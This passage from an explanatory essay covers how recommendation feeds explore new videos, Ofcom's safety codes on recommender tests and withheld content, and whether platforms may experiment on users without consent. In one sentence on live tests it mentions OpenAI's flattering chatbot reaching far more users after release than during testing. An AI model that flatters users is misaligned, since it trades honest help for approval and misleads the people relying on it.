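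Regular testing would help only if TikTok measured something besides viewing, such as the share of the most exposed users' feeds devoted to one sensitive topic.

An operator could also limit repetition directly, for instance by letting no sensitive topic fill more than a tenth of anyone's feed. This would cap exploitation, but other videos would have to fill the freed slots, and if the system was less certain about those, the user would see more exploration. A regulator that reduced both exploration and repetition would therefore have to decide what should fill the feed, perhaps established videos on other subjects.

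### Safety metrics and held-back content in Britain

British rules deal more directly with testing and with which items a feed may explore. Eastern Eye reports that the Online Safety Act requires services to assess how their recommendation algorithms might expose young users to dangerous content, and that they risk fines of up to 10% of global revenue. Ofcom, the communications regulator, publishes codes of practice on how to comply. A service that follows the codes counts as meeting its duties, but it may also meet them in other ways.

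Ofcom's code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, includes a measure on live tests of recommender systems. The measure applies to services that already run such tests and have at least a medium risk of two or more listed kinds of illegal content. When these services test a change, they should collect safety metrics to help them judge whether it would expose users to more of that content. These are guardrail metrics of the kind discussed under theory, and services can consider them before releasing the change to everyone.

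The measure doesn't oblige a service to run tests. It also applies only to illegal content, and a clip about extreme dieting is usually legal for adults to watch. Small platforms may lack the traffic to measure rare content.

Other rules restrict which items a feed can recommend. Ofcom's code for protecting children, in force since July 2025, advises services to keep content out of children's recommended feeds when there are signs that it promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed a similar measure for illegal content that would cover users of all ages. Services would withhold suspect content from recommendations until someone had reviewed it. Such a proposal creates no duty until it becomes part of an approved code.

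In bandit terms, a held-back item has a propensity of zero. The rule removes the most suspicious items from exploration without changing the total amount of exploration. Suppose a classifier flags ten of the imaginary feed's 100 new videos, and those ten cause 200 of the 250 daily harms from new videos. If the feed holds them back and gives their slots to the other 90, new videos cause about 56 harms a day. If the ten flagged videos are just as harmful as the rest, the total stays at 250.

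Off-policy evaluation can't assess a video held back under the rule, so a reviewer has to judge it from its content. Creators whose videos the classifier flags by mistake lose viewers while they wait for review, and a video about today's news may be worthless by the time the reviewer clears it.

CCDH's result shows how such a rule can fall short. Its British test took place after the children's code came into force and used the account of a supposed 13-year-old, yet about one in ten recommendations was harmful. Google removed those videos after CCDH identified them. Either YouTube's systems hadn't flagged the videos earlier, or YouTube had recommended them despite a flag.

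### Experimenting without consent

These rules restrict what a feed may show, but none requires an operator to ask users before experimenting on them. In 2016, Bird and colleagues argued that autonomous experimentation raises risks that were largely overlooked in the controversies over experiments on platforms such as Facebook, and that some of the usual remedies are hard to apply to it.

Consent is one of those remedies. Kuaishou inserted random videos without telling its users, so nobody could refuse. Most people would probably not have minded, but a viewer recovering from an eating disorder would have had good reason to opt out of unvetted videos. She would bear the risk mainly for other people's benefit, and in medicine that is a reason to ask for consent first.

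Ethical review is another remedy. A review board could examine the rules a bandit algorithm follows when it experiments, including which videos qualify, how many each user may receive, which users the system leaves out and what would make it stop. The board could not review every experiment, as it can when a researcher compares two versions of a page, because the algorithm chooses a new experiment for each impression and no board could examine a million a day.

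Defenders of live tests usually reply that users never consented to the existing system either. An operator that switches everyone to a new ranking without a test is also experimenting on them, but it exposes more people and learns less. Anyone who objects to a 1% test should therefore object even more to an untested launch. The case of OpenAI's flattering chatbot supports part of this argument, since far more people used it after the release than during the small live test.

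This reply works best when both versions would be acceptable for everyone and nobody knows which is better, as when an operator compares two layouts. Showing an unvetted video to a vulnerable person may not meet these conditions, because an operator that suspected the danger shouldn't show it to her with or without a test. The reply also assumes that the operator learns from the experiment what is good for users, so an operator that defends experiments as a way to protect users has to measure more than engagement.

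Asking for consent in the terms of service informs almost nobody, while asking separately would leave the operator with an unrepresentative group. If people with eating disorders mostly refused, the log would contain few of their responses to new videos. The operator might then test a video mostly on people it was unlikely to hurt and release it to everyone.

As a compromise, platforms can make exploration visible and easy to avoid. Chen and Hegde's row of random titles, labelled "Something Completely Different", comes close to this because viewers could see that the row was unusual and scroll past it. An app that plays one video at a time could mark its exploratory videos or offer a setting that turns them off, though both would affect how people responded. Neither measure is enough for children, who can't give informed consent alone. A platform can exempt them from exploration only if it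 knows which users are children.
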